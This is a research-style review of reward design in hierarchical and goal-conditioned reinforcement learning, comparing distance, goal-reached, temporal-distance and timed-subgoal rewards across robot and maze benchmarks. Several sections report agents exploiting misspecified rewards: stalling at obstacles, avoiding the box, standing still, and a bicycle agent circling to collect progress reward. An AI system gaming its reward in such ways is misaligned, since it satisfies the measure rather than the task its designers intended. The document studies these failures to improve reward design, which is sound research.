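- The experimenter could replace the distance with its square. For vectors of equal length, the negative squared distance equals twice the inner product minus a constant, so it no longer puts extra weight on the final approach. If that weight was the problem, performance should improve.

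Reporting the lengths of the state and goal vectors would also help. If the lengths hardly vary, the formulas differ mainly in how they distribute reward along the way.

### Distance against reaching the goal

Levy and colleagues compared HAC, which uses a goal-reached reward, with HIRO on three simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, moving a robot arm to a target, and walking an ant to a target. The two-level version of HAC had a much higher success rate than HIRO on all three.

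This is a comparison of whole systems, and at least four other differences could account for the result:

- HAC uses hindsight at both levels. It copies old experience and replaces the original goal with a state that the agent actually reached, so even a failed attempt provides an example of success. HIRO does not.
- HAC trains its manager as if the worker were already perfect, while HIRO relabels old subgoals to fit the current worker.
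- HAC sometimes tests whether the worker can reach a subgoal and penalises the manager if it can't.
- Levy and colleagues set HAC's thresholds for reaching a goal or subgoal by hand.

The effect of hindsight is hard to separate from that of the reward, because a goal-reached reward gives an untrained worker almost no signal without hindsight. Nachum and colleagues tested something similar with a distance reward by relabelling the experience of HIRO's worker with randomly chosen goals. This sped up learning at first, but performance soon levelled off. They suggest that the worker then had to learn to satisfy almost any goal, including many that the manager would never set.

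An outside test did not reproduce HAC's advantage over HIRO. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) ran both systems' published code on a larger ant maze. Neither reached the goal within 2 million steps with a sparse task reward. HIRO learned with a dense task reward, but more slowly than the paper's own planning method. The experimenters could not get HAC to work well with either reward, noting that it has several complex settings. The tasks were different, so this doesn't refute Levy and colleagues, but it shows how much such a comparison can depend on the task and the tuning.

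Experiments on agents without a manager give cleaner evidence. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares dense rewards, which guide the agent at every step, with a constant penalty for each step until the agent reaches the goal. HAC's worker receives essentially the same penalty. Agents trained with dense rewards learned faster, but those trained with the constant penalty ended up performing better, even when the experimenters scored both by the dense reward.

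An agent trained on the dense reward thus collected less of that reward than an agent trained on a different one, so it can't have been maximising the dense reward. Agents learned quickly and reliably from the constant penalty, provided their initial policy already reached the goal often enough. A manager might help a worker meet this condition by setting subgoals close to it, but the paper does not test a hierarchy.

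Designers using goal-reached rewards must still decide how exact a match to require. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different test at each level. The manager's training counts a goal as reached when the state passes the environment's success test, so it treats states that are equivalent for the task as the same. The worker must match its target exactly in every coordinate, because the designers want precise control over short distances. This rules out credit for a partial match, but it also makes the worker match details that may not matter to the task.

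### What task scores leave out

A task score depends on both the manager's choices and the worker's behaviour. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) partly separates the two effects. It adds a reward derived from a graph of the environment to HIRO and HRAC, either for the manager, for the worker or for both, and tests them on ant mazes and Ant Gather. Adding the reward for both levels worked best. Adding it only for the manager helped more than adding it only for the worker, especially with sparse task rewards. On these tasks, better subgoals apparently helped more than a refined reward for reaching them, although the original distance reward stayed in place throughout.

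Nachum and colleagues report only task scores for HIRO's cosine experiment, so their results can't show whether a low score came from the reward formula or from a worker that hadn't learned. A worker that moved very slowly in exactly the right direction would have earned nearly the maximum subgoal reward and still failed the maze, and the formula would be at fault. A worker that never learned to walk would also have failed, but it would have earned little subgoal reward.

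Even a high success rate, such as HIRO's 0.99 on Ant Maze, doesn't show that the worker reached its subgoals, because the manager can compensate for a worker that stops short by setting subgoals further away.

A few extra measurements would help show whether the cosine-trained workers were crawling or had learned poorly. An experimenter could record the subgoal reward in each window, how far the worker moved, and its remaining distance from the subgoal, with the body's position recorded separately from the joints. The experimenter could also score every trained worker under every reward formula. If the cosine-trained workers earned high cosine rewards while covering little ground, that would be direct evidence of crawling. If they earned less cosine reward than the distance-trained workers, the problem would lie in learning, as in the 2024 comparison of dense and sparse rewards.

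Even these measurements would miss side effects that neither worker reward penalises. *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives* (2022) compares two rewards for robot arms, without a manager. One penalises the distance to the goal at every step, and the other penalises it only at the last step, while still penalising energy use throughout. Both produced movements of similar precision, but the second used about a tenth of the energy in a box-pushing task and about a hundredth in a reaching task. Penalising distance at every step had encouraged fast, wasteful movement, which the final distance from the goal did not reveal.

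## Experiments that change what the worker's reward measures

The comparisons so far mostly varied the reward formula. Other experiments keep all or most of the formula and change its input coordinates, their units, or what counts as being close to a goal. If workers learn whatever is easiest to match, these changes should affect task performance.

### The units in HIRO's reward

The wide ranges that HIRO's manager has for horizontal position bias the worker's reward towards moving the body, which happens to suit mazes.

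*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* tests how much HIRO depends on this bias by dividing each coordinate's error by its range:

$$r_t=-\left\lVert\frac{s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}}{R}\right\rVert_2$$

$R$ lists the 15 ranges, and each coordinate is divided by its own range. After this division, an error of 0.03 in one of the joint angles with a narrower range counts as much as an error of one unit in distance walked.

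The experimenters trained HIRO with this reward three times on Ant Maze and tested it on three targets. It could reach only the nearest, at position $(16,0)$. (One sentence in the paper attributes this result to the reward without rescaling, but the plot's caption and the surrounding argument show that it belongs to the rescaled one.) With the original reward, Nachum and colleagues' HIRO had reached the far end of the maze in 99% of tests.

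Even the nearest target is 16 units from the start, so the worker had learned to walk and not just to hold a pose. The success rates don't show whether it walked too slowly, stopped short of its subgoals or followed them badly. Rescaling also shrinks the whole reward, which can disturb learning by itself. Dividing every coordinate by the same number would show how much of the damage comes from the smaller reward.

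A second test used Nachum and colleagues' later system, which learns its own goal space. Restricting the goal space's input to HIRO's 15 coordinates made no difference, but when the experimenters also divided those coordinates by their ranges, the agent reached none of the targets. The learned goal space apparently gave more weight to position because its values were large. The experimenters also had to adjust the manager's subgoal range and exploration noise, so this test isolates the cause less well.

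### Taking away the ant's position

In *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) went further and removed position altogether. They ran HIRO's published code on Ant Gather with and without the ant's true horizontal position. In their version of the task, the ant's only other inputs are readings from its own body and a sensor that gives the distance to the nearest apple and bomb in each of ten directions.

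HIRO did well only when its goal space included the ant's position. Li and colleagues explain that without position coordinates, a manager can't send the ant to a particular place. In terms of the representation bound, no subgoal then produces the behaviour the task needs. A worker could match every remaining coordinate without going to the apples.

The sensors do provide enough information for the task. Li and colleagues' system, HiPPO, learned from their readings and scored up to 3.84, compared with 2.25 for an agent without a hierarchy. These scores aren't comparable with HIRO's 3.02 in the earlier experiments, because the episodes were ten times as long. HiPPO's lower level learns from the task reward and has no subgoals to match.

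This is weaker evidence about the worker's reward than the rescaling test. Removing position changes what the manager and worker observe as well as what the reward measures, and any of these changes could have caused the failure.

### Matching the robot or moving the object

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of measuring closeness to a goal in LEXA, an agent without a manager. LEXA learns a model of its environment from camera images. One policy explores, and another uses images from past experience as goals and practises reaching them in sequences that the model imagines. At test time, the second policy has to reproduce a goal image that the experimenters chose.

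The first reward is the cosine between the latent vectors of the current state and the goal. The second is the negative of a temporal distance, a prediction of how many steps separate two images. LEXA trains the predictor to output $k/H$ for two states $k$ steps apart in an imagined run of the goal-reaching policy, where $H$ is the length of the run. It also trains the predictor to output the maximum distance, 1, for pairs of states from different runs.

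Mendonca and colleagues trained each version three times and measured success at the last step of the episode:

| Environment | What the goal images require | Cosine | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 12 body poses | 73.1% | 36.7% |
| Quadruped | 12 body poses | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| RoboBins | 8 tasks: moving the arm, or one or two blocks, to within 10 cm | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Kitchen | 12 tasks with objects such as a kettle, a cabinet and a light switch | 6.0% | 37.5% |

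The cosine reward did better when the task was to match the robot's own body, and much worse when the robot had to move something else. Mendonca and colleagues explain that a robot can easily match its own body to the goal image, whereas moving an object takes much more work. Matching the body raises the cosine reward a lot, so the resulting policies ignored the objects.

A temporal distance changes this balance. Suppose the arm is 3 steps from its place in the goal image and the block is 12 steps from its own. Correcting only the arm leaves about 12 steps, while moving the block into place and ending with the arm 3 steps out of position leaves only 3. The second outcome earns more reward, no matter how little of the image the block takes up.

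The results within RoboBins fit this explanation. Some of its goals involve only the arm, and the cosine reward handled the simple goals well. Most of the gap between the two rewards came from the three tasks with two blocks. But Mendonca and colleagues did not report separate errors for the robot and the objects, and the two rewards differ in formula as well as in what they measure.

They attribute the cosine's better results on body poses to faster learning, since the temporal distance has to be learned from scratch. Counting steps may also be too coarse to separate similar poses. If the robot can correct a small error in one step, a nearly correct pose and an exact one differ by at most one step.

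### When the object is small

Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues came closer to holding the formula fixed in a later study, *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024). They trained their own implementation of LEXA entirely on previously recorded data and tested it on one task where only a robot arm moves and three where the arm has to move an object.

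LEXA with the cosine reward was the best method on the arm-only task but failed on the three object tasks. Ferraro and colleagues then used a model that keeps a separate latent vector for each object. They computed the cosine from the object's vector alone, so the robot's pose no longer counted towards the reward. This version beat both forms of LEXA on all three object tasks. The model and the policy's inputs also changed, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement.

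The scores need some care. Ferraro and colleagues use

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p_g\rVert}{\lVert p_g\rVert}\right)$$

where $p$ is the object's position and $p_g$ its target. A perfect placement scores 1. But objects normally start near the origin, and one that stays there scores $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. When the target came as coordinates, the object-only cosine scored 0.73 for moving a cube, 0.70 for placing one on a shelf and 0.43 for picking up and placing one. The last score is barely better than leaving the object alone. With goal images, scores were about 10% lower.

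Another experiment by Ferraro and colleagues suggests why small objects are poorly represented in a latent space. These models learn by reconstructing their inputs, so objects that cover more pixels have more influence on training. The researchers drew the target for a robot arm at different sizes. When the target was less than 5 pixels across, the model had trouble representing its position, and the policy had trouble reaching it. Pixel counts thus give some features more weight in a learned space without anyone choosing to, much as units do in HIRO's distance.

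### What a temporal distance can get wrong

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes temporal distance as a more grounded reward than spatial distance because it reflects progress towards the goal. How well it does so depends on the data used to train the predictor. LEXA trains its predictor on runs of its own policy, so the predictions reflect how long that policy takes, which may be much longer than necessary. If the policy takes 12 steps for a move that could take 4, the predictor learns something close to 12. Mendonca and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the true minimum as the policy improves, so LEXA keeps retraining the predictor on new runs.

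The predictor can also make a risky route look short. Suppose a move reaches the goal in 5 steps once in 100 attempts and otherwise never gets there. The successful run supplies a training pair with a distance of 5, but the 99 failures supply no pair that ends at the goal. The pairs from different runs only partly correct this, because they make up a tenth of the training data and can include states that are actually close.

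A goal that the policy has never approached causes a different problem. If no run has moved the block, every state may look equally far from a goal image with the block moved, and the reward gives no guidance. The same happens with goals beyond the predictor's maximum distance. An older temporal-distance method in Mendonca and colleagues' comparison, which lacked LEXA's separate exploration policy, solved none of the kitchen tasks and 35.4% of those in RoboBins, which they attribute to poor exploration. LEXA's temporal distance also generally did poorly in Ferraro and colleagues' experiments with recorded data. They suspect that it needed more data, but did not test this.

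Even an exact step count measures only speed, so a worker with this reward would still take the shorter route through the glasses.

### Reachability in manager-worker systems

HRAC uses a related distance to restrict the manager. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the shortest transition distance as

$$d(s,s')=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[T_{s,s'}\mid\pi\big]$$

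where $T_{s,s'}$ is the number of steps before the agent first reaches $s'$ from $s$. The minimum is over all policies, so a clumsy worker does not make two places count as further apart.

HRAC doesn't calculate this number, because it only has to determine whether a subgoal is within $k$ steps, the length of a window. For the ant tasks, it divides the floor into squares and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of squares the ant has visited. An entry changes permanently from 0 to 1 once any run gets from one square to the other within $k$ steps. A network learns to reproduce the table and generalise it to new places, and its output determines when HRAC penalises the manager.

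The table addresses the problem of clumsy runs because one efficient run is enough to mark two squares as close. In a noisy environment, though, one lucky run is also enough to mark them as close, even if the trip usually takes longer.

Over five training runs per method, HRAC learned faster and reached higher final performance than HIRO on all four ant tasks. In a grid maze with frequent task rewards, it only matched HIRO. Replacing HRAC's learned reachability table with a perfect one made little difference, so the learned table was evidently good enough. Training the network directly on pairs from stored runs, without the table, made performance much worse. How a system collects its reachability data can therefore matter as much as how it defines distance.

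HRAC restricts the manager to nearby subgoals, but the worker's reward is still based on straight-line distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that this restriction does not reduce task reward in an environment without randomness. The proof assumes that the worker reaches its subgoal in the fewest possible steps, so it does not cover a worker that stalls behind a wall. HRAC also did well on two robot-arm tasks, but the manager's outputs controlled the arm directly, so these results aren't evidence about workers.

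G4RL, the graph method from *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, does change the worker's reward. It stores visited states as the nodes of a graph and counts the moves between them. An encoder $E$ then learns a vector for each state, so that the inner product of two vectors approximates the number of moves between those states, divided by the largest count in the graph. The worker's reward becomes

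$$-\lVert\phi(s_{t+1})-g_t\rVert^2+\alpha\,E(\phi(s_{t+1}))^\top E(g_t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) reports that G4RL also improved the learning curves of two other manager-worker systems, HESS and HLPS, averaged over 20 runs, though training took about twice as long. In these systems too, the manager's extra reward helped more than the worker's. Zhang thinks this is because the manager's term encourages reachable subgoals, while the worker's mainly refines local movement.

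The old distance term may also limit the new term's effect on the worker. In the wall example, the worker can stay 1 unit from its subgoal or make the eight-step detour. With squared distances and no discounting, the distance term totals −10 over ten steps if the worker stays and −59 if it takes the detour. The encoder's training targets lie between 0 and 1. If its outputs stay in that range, the new term can add at most $10\alpha$ to the detour's total. Even if the new term added nothing for staying, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 4.9 for the detour to have the higher total reward over the ten steps.

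The graph counts how often the agent has made a move, not how many steps the move takes. If the agent has crossed one doorway 100 times and an equally easy one 5 times, their targets can differ by a factor of 20. The graph also treats every move as reversible, although in Ant Push the ant can't always undo a push. G4RL still improved results there, but Zhang says more evidence is needed from irreversible environments.

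### Choosing what to measure

The rescaling test and LEXA support opposite changes to the reward. In the maze, HIRO did worse when joint angles counted as much as position, so the better reward gave posture little weight. LEXA's pose tasks depended entirely on posture, and a reward that favoured it worked well there but was nearly useless in the kitchen. No single weighting of coordinates would suit all these tasks, and a worker trained only on subgoals gets no information about which weighting it needs.

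*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* provides more direct evidence from experiments with two-legged robots. The workers learned in an empty environment to reach target values for different combinations of five features: forward position, height, torso rotation and the position of each foot. The reward was always the reduction in distance to the subgoal, with every feature rescaled to the same range. The experimenters then trained managers on tasks such as jumping hurdles, passing under bars and climbing stairs, varying which features the subgoals specified. The best combination differed from task to task.

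Adding features gave the manager finer control but made subgoals harder to reach. Some subgoals were physically impossible, because the positions a foot can reach form a rough half-moon, while training drew targets from a box. The training reward was a poor guide to how many subgoals a worker could reach reliably, so the experimenters had to train a separate estimator on a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and 0 otherwise.

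The full system adds a policy that learns from the task reward which features the worker should match, and can change that choice during an episode. On every task, the system did at least as well as a manager that always had to specify all five features.

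## Experiments on obstacles, timing and damage on the way to a subgoal

Even with well-chosen coordinates and units, the value of a subgoal can depend on how the worker gets there. A wall may block the direct route, or a moving platform may not be in place when the worker arrives. The worker may also break something on the way. Experimenters have studied obstacles and timing in some detail but have rarely counted damage.

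### Stalling at obstacles

Trott and colleagues trained agents with the distance reward described earlier, which depends only on where an episode ends. In their simplest task, a point moves through a two-dimensional maze for up to 50 steps, observing only its own coordinates and the goal's. The agent learned to exploit a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five training runs.

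Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, works like this:

1. The agent runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal.
2. The final state of each episode becomes an "anti-goal" $\bar g$ for the other. An episode that reaches the goal $g$ earns 1. Any other episode, ending in state $s$, earns $\min[0,\; d(s,\bar g)-d(s,g)]$, where $d$ is distance.
3. Training discards the episode that ended closer to the goal, unless it reached the goal or the two episodes ended within a set distance $\epsilon$ of each other.
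4. The remaining episodes update the policy.

While the agent is stuck, the closer episode usually ends where it gets stuck, so nobody has to locate the trap by hand. Suppose one episode ends against a wall, 1 unit from the goal. If the other episode ends 0.3 units from that spot and 1.2 units from the goal, it earns $-0.9$. If it ends partway round the wall, 4 units from both the spot and the goal, it earns 0, whereas the distance reward would give it $-4$. Once the agent reaches the goal reliably, both episodes earn only the goal-reached reward of 1.

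With this change, the agent solved the point maze in all five runs. In long U-shaped corridors, where nearly every point on the way is further from the goal than the trap is, the method worked only with a carefully chosen $\epsilon$.

A distance reward can also stall an agent when there is no obstacle. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a pattern. It never had to increase its distance from the goal. But early in training it switched pixels almost at random, which usually made the match worse, so it learned to stop. In a Minecraft building task, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame both problems.

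Trott and colleagues describe a manager for only one of these agents, an ant in a U-shaped maze. They varied the manager's training but not the worker's. A manager trained with the distance reward couldn't get the ant past the wall, while one trained with Sibling Rivalry could. This is evidence that a manager can get stuck too, but it doesn't test the worker's reward.

HIRO's manager also learned from distance to the final target, yet HIRO solved a similar maze. This is possibly because HIRO was trained with the target moved around the maze, whereas Trott and colleagues kept the start and goal at opposite ends.

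With Sibling Rivalry, a worker would attempt each subgoal twice, ideally from the same state. Returning to the same state is easy in a simulator but awkward on a real robot, although Trott and colleagues found the method also worked when the two starting states differed.

### Learning not to touch the box

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested distance rewards on a simulated robot arm, without a manager. The arm had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard reward was $-1$ for each step that the object was outside a set tolerance of its target, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with this reward and hindsight, the relabelling technique that HAC later adopted, solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

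They then replaced the reward with

$$\lambda\,|g-s|^p-|g-s'|^p$$

where $g$ is the target and $s$ and $s'$ are the object's positions before and after the action. With $\lambda=0$ this is a distance reward, and with $\lambda=1$ it rewards progress. They tried several versions, with and without hindsight, and no agent learned any of the tasks. Rescaling the distances, or adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object, didn't help either.

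The progress reward is less of an alternative than it looks. Let $d_t$ be the distance after $t$ steps, raised to the power $p$. If the rewards continue forever, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(d_t-d_{t+1})=d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change $d_0$, and the rest of the formula is the distance reward's return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so both rewards have the same best policies. The formula applies here because training used a discount factor of 0.98 and continued the value estimate past the end of each episode.

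Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. One is that the distance reward differs from the test for success, which only checks whether the object ends up close enough. The other is that the distance reward penalises clumsy attempts, and in some experiments they saw agents learn not to touch the box.

Touching the box can lose reward under the squared distance, which did best among these rewards. Suppose the box is 20 cm from its target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction. The average squared distance rises from 400 to 425 cm², so the arm loses reward on average. Under the standard reward, a bad push loses no additional reward if the box was already outside the tolerance.

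A worker would face the same problem if its subgoals included the position of an object it couldn't yet control. HIRO avoids this in Ant Push because its goal space leaves out the block. The worker can therefore practise pushing without a penalty, but it also isn't rewarded for where the block ends up.

The experiment covers only simple distance rewards. A NeurIPS reviewer called the result interesting but asked for a similar test on a task where shaped rewards were already known to work. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* provides both shaped and sparse rewards for a later set of simulated robot tasks, but recommends the sparse ones as more realistic for robotics.

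### Arriving at the wrong moment

HAC's step penalty favours arriving as early as possible. This suits a maze where nothing else moves, but Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* that it can cause trouble when the environment changes on its own.

Suppose a robot has to board a platform that arrives after 20 time steps. Early in training, a slow worker takes 20 steps to reach the edge, and the manager learns that this subgoal works. Later the worker gets there in 8 steps, which is 12 too early. The manager could fill the time with extra subgoals, but it would need more of them each time the worker got faster.

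HAC's relabelling doesn't solve this problem. It corrects the subgoal in the stored experience, but that experience also includes the platform's position on arrival, which depends on how long the worker took. A slow worker and a fast one can therefore produce different results for the same subgoal. Adding the platform's position to the subgoal would remove the contradiction, but the manager would then have to predict the platform's movement to set subgoals the worker could achieve.

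Gürtler and colleagues' system, HiTS, gives each subgoal a deadline:

1. The manager chooses a target $g$ and a number of steps $\Delta t$.
2. The worker acts on the target and the number of steps left.
3. Control returns to the manager when the countdown reaches zero, whether or not the worker has succeeded.
4. The worker earns 1 if it is within tolerance of the target at that moment. It earns 0 otherwise, and 0 on every earlier step.

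The worker gets no reward just for reaching a subgoal early, because it must still be there at the deadline. The manager receives the task rewards collected in the meantime, minus a fixed penalty for each subgoal. The penalty discourages it from setting a new subgoal at every step.

Gürtler and colleagues prove that if the agent doesn't affect the moving parts of the environment, relabelled experience stays valid as the worker improves. A robot breaks this condition when it hits a tennis ball, but the manager can set a deadline for the moment of contact. In their tennis task, the gap between contact and the nearest deadline shrank during training.

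They compared HiTS with HAC on three tasks with moving parts:

- In Platforms, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right time to use it later. HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%, while HAC levelled off at about 40%.
- In Drawbridge, a ship that can't brake has to unfurl its sails so that it passes the bridge just after it opens. HiTS learned the timing. HAC's average score was even lower than that of an agent without a hierarchy, which simply unfurled the sails at once.
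- In Tennis2D, a robot arm has to return a ball to a target area. HiTS succeeded about 40% of the time after 20 million steps. HAC returned a small fraction of the balls at first, but got worse after about 1.5 million steps.

In some Platforms runs, HAC also solved the task and later stopped solving it. Gürtler and colleagues attribute the declines on both tasks to the worker getting faster. A worker that gets better at earning its own reward can therefore make the whole system worse at its task, even though the manager is still learning. But the researchers didn't vary the worker's speed separately, and results on Platforms and Tennis2D differed widely between runs.

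A version of HAC that gave each subgoal a time by which the worker should reach it, but left HAC's rules unchanged, did worse on Platforms than ordinary HAC. If the worker missed that time, it kept pursuing a subgoal it could no longer achieve until it ran out of steps.

With a deadline of ten steps, the four-step route through the glasses and the six-step safe route both earn 1, so the worker no longer prefers the damaging route but still has no reason to avoid it. The proof for HiTS requires that the manager's reward not depend on the agent's actions or state between deadlines. This is much the same restriction as HAC's path-independent reward, so the guarantee would not cover a penalty for hitting the glasses on the way.

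### How close counts as arrival

HAC and HiTS both need a threshold to decide whether the worker has reached its subgoal. In *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024) multiplied the original, hand-tuned thresholds by factors from 0.25 to 4. They trained each version five times and averaged the success rate over the last 10% of training. Besides Drawbridge and Platforms, they used a pendulum that the agent must swing upright and a robot arm that must reach a target.

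| Task and system | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | Original | ×2 | ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge, HAC | 97.5% | 60.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Drawbridge, HiTS | 99.9% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Platforms, HAC | 37.0% | 27.6% | 43.5% | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Platforms, HiTS | 66.8% | 75.8% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| Pendulum, HAC | 47.3% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 77.1% | 64.9% |
| Pendulum, HiTS | 81.2% | 91.7% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 70.8% |
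| Robot arm, HAC | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.1% |
| Robot arm, HiTS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 93.1% |

On Platforms, both systems failed in most episodes with the loosest threshold. This fits the concern that a worker can earn its reward without getting close enough to the subgoal to help the task. A very tight threshold can also hurt, because an untrained worker then rarely earns any reward. That may explain why HAC scored lower on the pendulum at a quarter of the original threshold, although results varied widely between runs.

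More surprisingly, HAC got through Drawbridge in 10.8% of episodes with the original threshold but in 97.5% with a quarter of that threshold. The low rate fits Gürtler and colleagues' explanation that HAC's worker can't wait. The rate may rise because a stricter threshold makes the worker miss more subgoals and use all its allotted steps, which in effect makes the ship wait. Gürtler and colleagues also scored the time taken, so a slow but safe passage would look worse in their results than in this table. HAC's failure on Drawbridge still depends partly on the threshold, as well as on the missing deadline.

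The threshold also affects how often both systems penalise the manager for subgoals that the worker misses in tests. Bortkiewicz and colleagues warn that if these penalties outweigh the occasional task reward, the manager learns to set easy subgoals that the worker reliably reaches but that bring the task no closer to completion.

Their own method adjusts the threshold during training. It stores how far the worker ended from each of its last 1,000 subgoals, separately for each coordinate, and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of those distances. At the 0.1 quantile, only the closest tenth of recent attempts would pass in any one coordinate. On Drawbridge, starting from the original threshold, the 0.1 quantile raised HAC's success rate to 98.5%. But the 0.5 quantile gave only 2.4%, and on Platforms the 0.1 quantile gave 4.1%.

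An adaptive threshold depends on what the worker has recently achieved, which may be less precise than the task requires. If a worker regularly stops 10 cm from a button, half of its attempts will pass at the 0.5 quantile, even if none of them press it. A low quantile does, however, keep rewarding the worker for getting closer than usual. Workers on Platforms ended closer to their subgoals with the adaptive threshold than with a fixed one.

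### Damage along the way

Few studies directly measure the damage done by ordinary manager-worker systems. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (2024) warns that goal-reaching agents without constraints may hit nearby objects or damage themselves, but this warning doesn't establish how often that happens. HIRO's scores on Ant Gather subtract bombs from apples, so an average of 3 could mean three apples and no bombs, or six apples and three bombs.

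*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) comes closest to providing a baseline. It introduces ITES, a safer version of HRAC, and compares it with the original, whose worker has a plain distance reward. In the ant mazes, the cost is 1 for every step the ant spends too close to a wall. In a third task, a robot arm pushes an object, and the cost is 1 for every step the object spends in a hazardous area.

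In the C-shaped maze, HRAC and the two safer systems derived from it all succeeded in roughly 90% of episodes, so any difference in safety would not show up in success rates. ITES had an average cost of 15.2 per 500-step episode. Gorbov and colleagues report that it reduced costs by 42% but don't say compared with which system, and they show HRAC's costs only as curves. If the comparison is with HRAC's final cost, the unconstrained ant spent about 26 steps per episode too close to a wall, only slightly above the limit of 25 they set for this maze.

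In another experiment, Gorbov and colleagues kept the part of ITES that trains the manager to choose safe subgoals, but removed the part that trains the worker to avoid unsafe states. Costs became higher and more variable. They explain that the ant could enter the danger zone on its way to a safe subgoal. This is the best experimental evidence here for the damage described in the glasses example, because the subgoals themselves were chosen for safety.

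The costs measure closeness to a wall, not collisions, so they only approximate damage. The ant also can't sense the walls. In a fixed maze it could learn where they are from its own coordinates, but some of the cost may come from incomplete learning. To check whether the reward is also a cause, an experimenter could record each window's cost and whether the worker reached its subgoal. If a worker that had finished learning still had high costs in successful windows, that would suggest its reward was responsible.

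Low costs can also be misleading. In the C-shaped maze, several agents without a manager had low costs, one averaging only 6.8, but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues found that these agents mostly stood still, and attribute this to a local optimum of the distance reward. Training the agents to limit costs near walls also discouraged them from moving.

Safety and success don't always conflict. In the pushing task, ITES had an 18% higher success rate than HRAC. Gorbov and colleagues suggest that the cost also guided the arm towards better ways of doing the task.

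### Avoiding subgoals with unpredictable outcomes

Srivastava and Jerath try to prevent some accidents through the manager. Their system, S3, extends HRAC with a network that predicts where the agent will be at the end of a window, given its current state and subgoal. The network can represent several distinct outcomes, such as a block landing in a gap or getting stuck at the edge. S3 penalises the manager in proportion to the total variance of the prediction.

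For example, suppose a subgoal leaves the ant near position 0 half the time and near position 4 the other half, with a variance of 0.25 around each. Each position is 2 units from their average, which adds 4 to the variance, for a total of 4.25. A subgoal that reliably leaves the ant near position 4 has a variance of only 0.25, so its penalty is much smaller.

S3 applies the penalty through potential-based shaping. In each window, the manager's reward falls by $\beta$ times the variance of the subgoal it has just used and rises by $\beta$ times the variance of the one before. With a constant $\beta$ and no discounting, these terms cancel over an episode except for the penalty on the last subgoal, so any lasting preference for predictable subgoals must come mostly from how the manager learns.

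They trained S3, HIRO and HRAC five times each for 5 million steps. The table gives average success rates with standard errors:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 0.374 ± 0.054 | 0.059 ± 0.059 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 ± 0.107 | 0.134 ± 0.101 | 0.180 ± 0.180 |
| Ant Maze | 0.827 ± 0.024 | 0.790 ± 0.067 | 0.832 ± 0.039 |

S3 has a clear advantage only on Ant Fall. On Ant Push, HRAC's average equals its standard error, which can happen only if one of its five runs succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four failed completely. HIRO also did much worse on Ant Fall and Ant Push than in its original paper, where training lasted twice as long and the results were for the best policy from each run.

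Srivastava and Jerath also looked at damage in Ant Push, where pushing the block from the south side can permanently cut the ant off from its goal. They plotted sampled end states for one subgoal at three points in training. After 1 million steps, many of these states lay in the hazardous area. By 5 million, they formed a tight cluster outside it. The plots don't show how often the ant blocked its path, and a worker that was just getting better at following subgoals could produce the same change.

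Variance is also an imperfect measure of danger. If a worker knocks over the glasses every time it pursues a subgoal, the outcome doesn't vary, so S3 adds no penalty. The manager would then have to learn from the task reward to avoid that subgoal.

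## Behaviour observed in trained agents

Some of the evidence on misdirected rewards comes from researchers who watched their agents and described the agents' behaviour. These reports can establish that a behaviour occurs, but they are weaker evidence of its cause because nobody trained a matching agent with a different reward. Two well-known cases involve agents without a manager.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

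Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes the balancing stage. The agent observed the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars, and how both were changing, and it could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling, and it fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

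A penalty for falling gives an agent riding a bicycle no reason to head in any particular direction. In their paper on shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell describe an agent that was also rewarded for progress towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward on each lap for covering the same ground, and never reached the goal.

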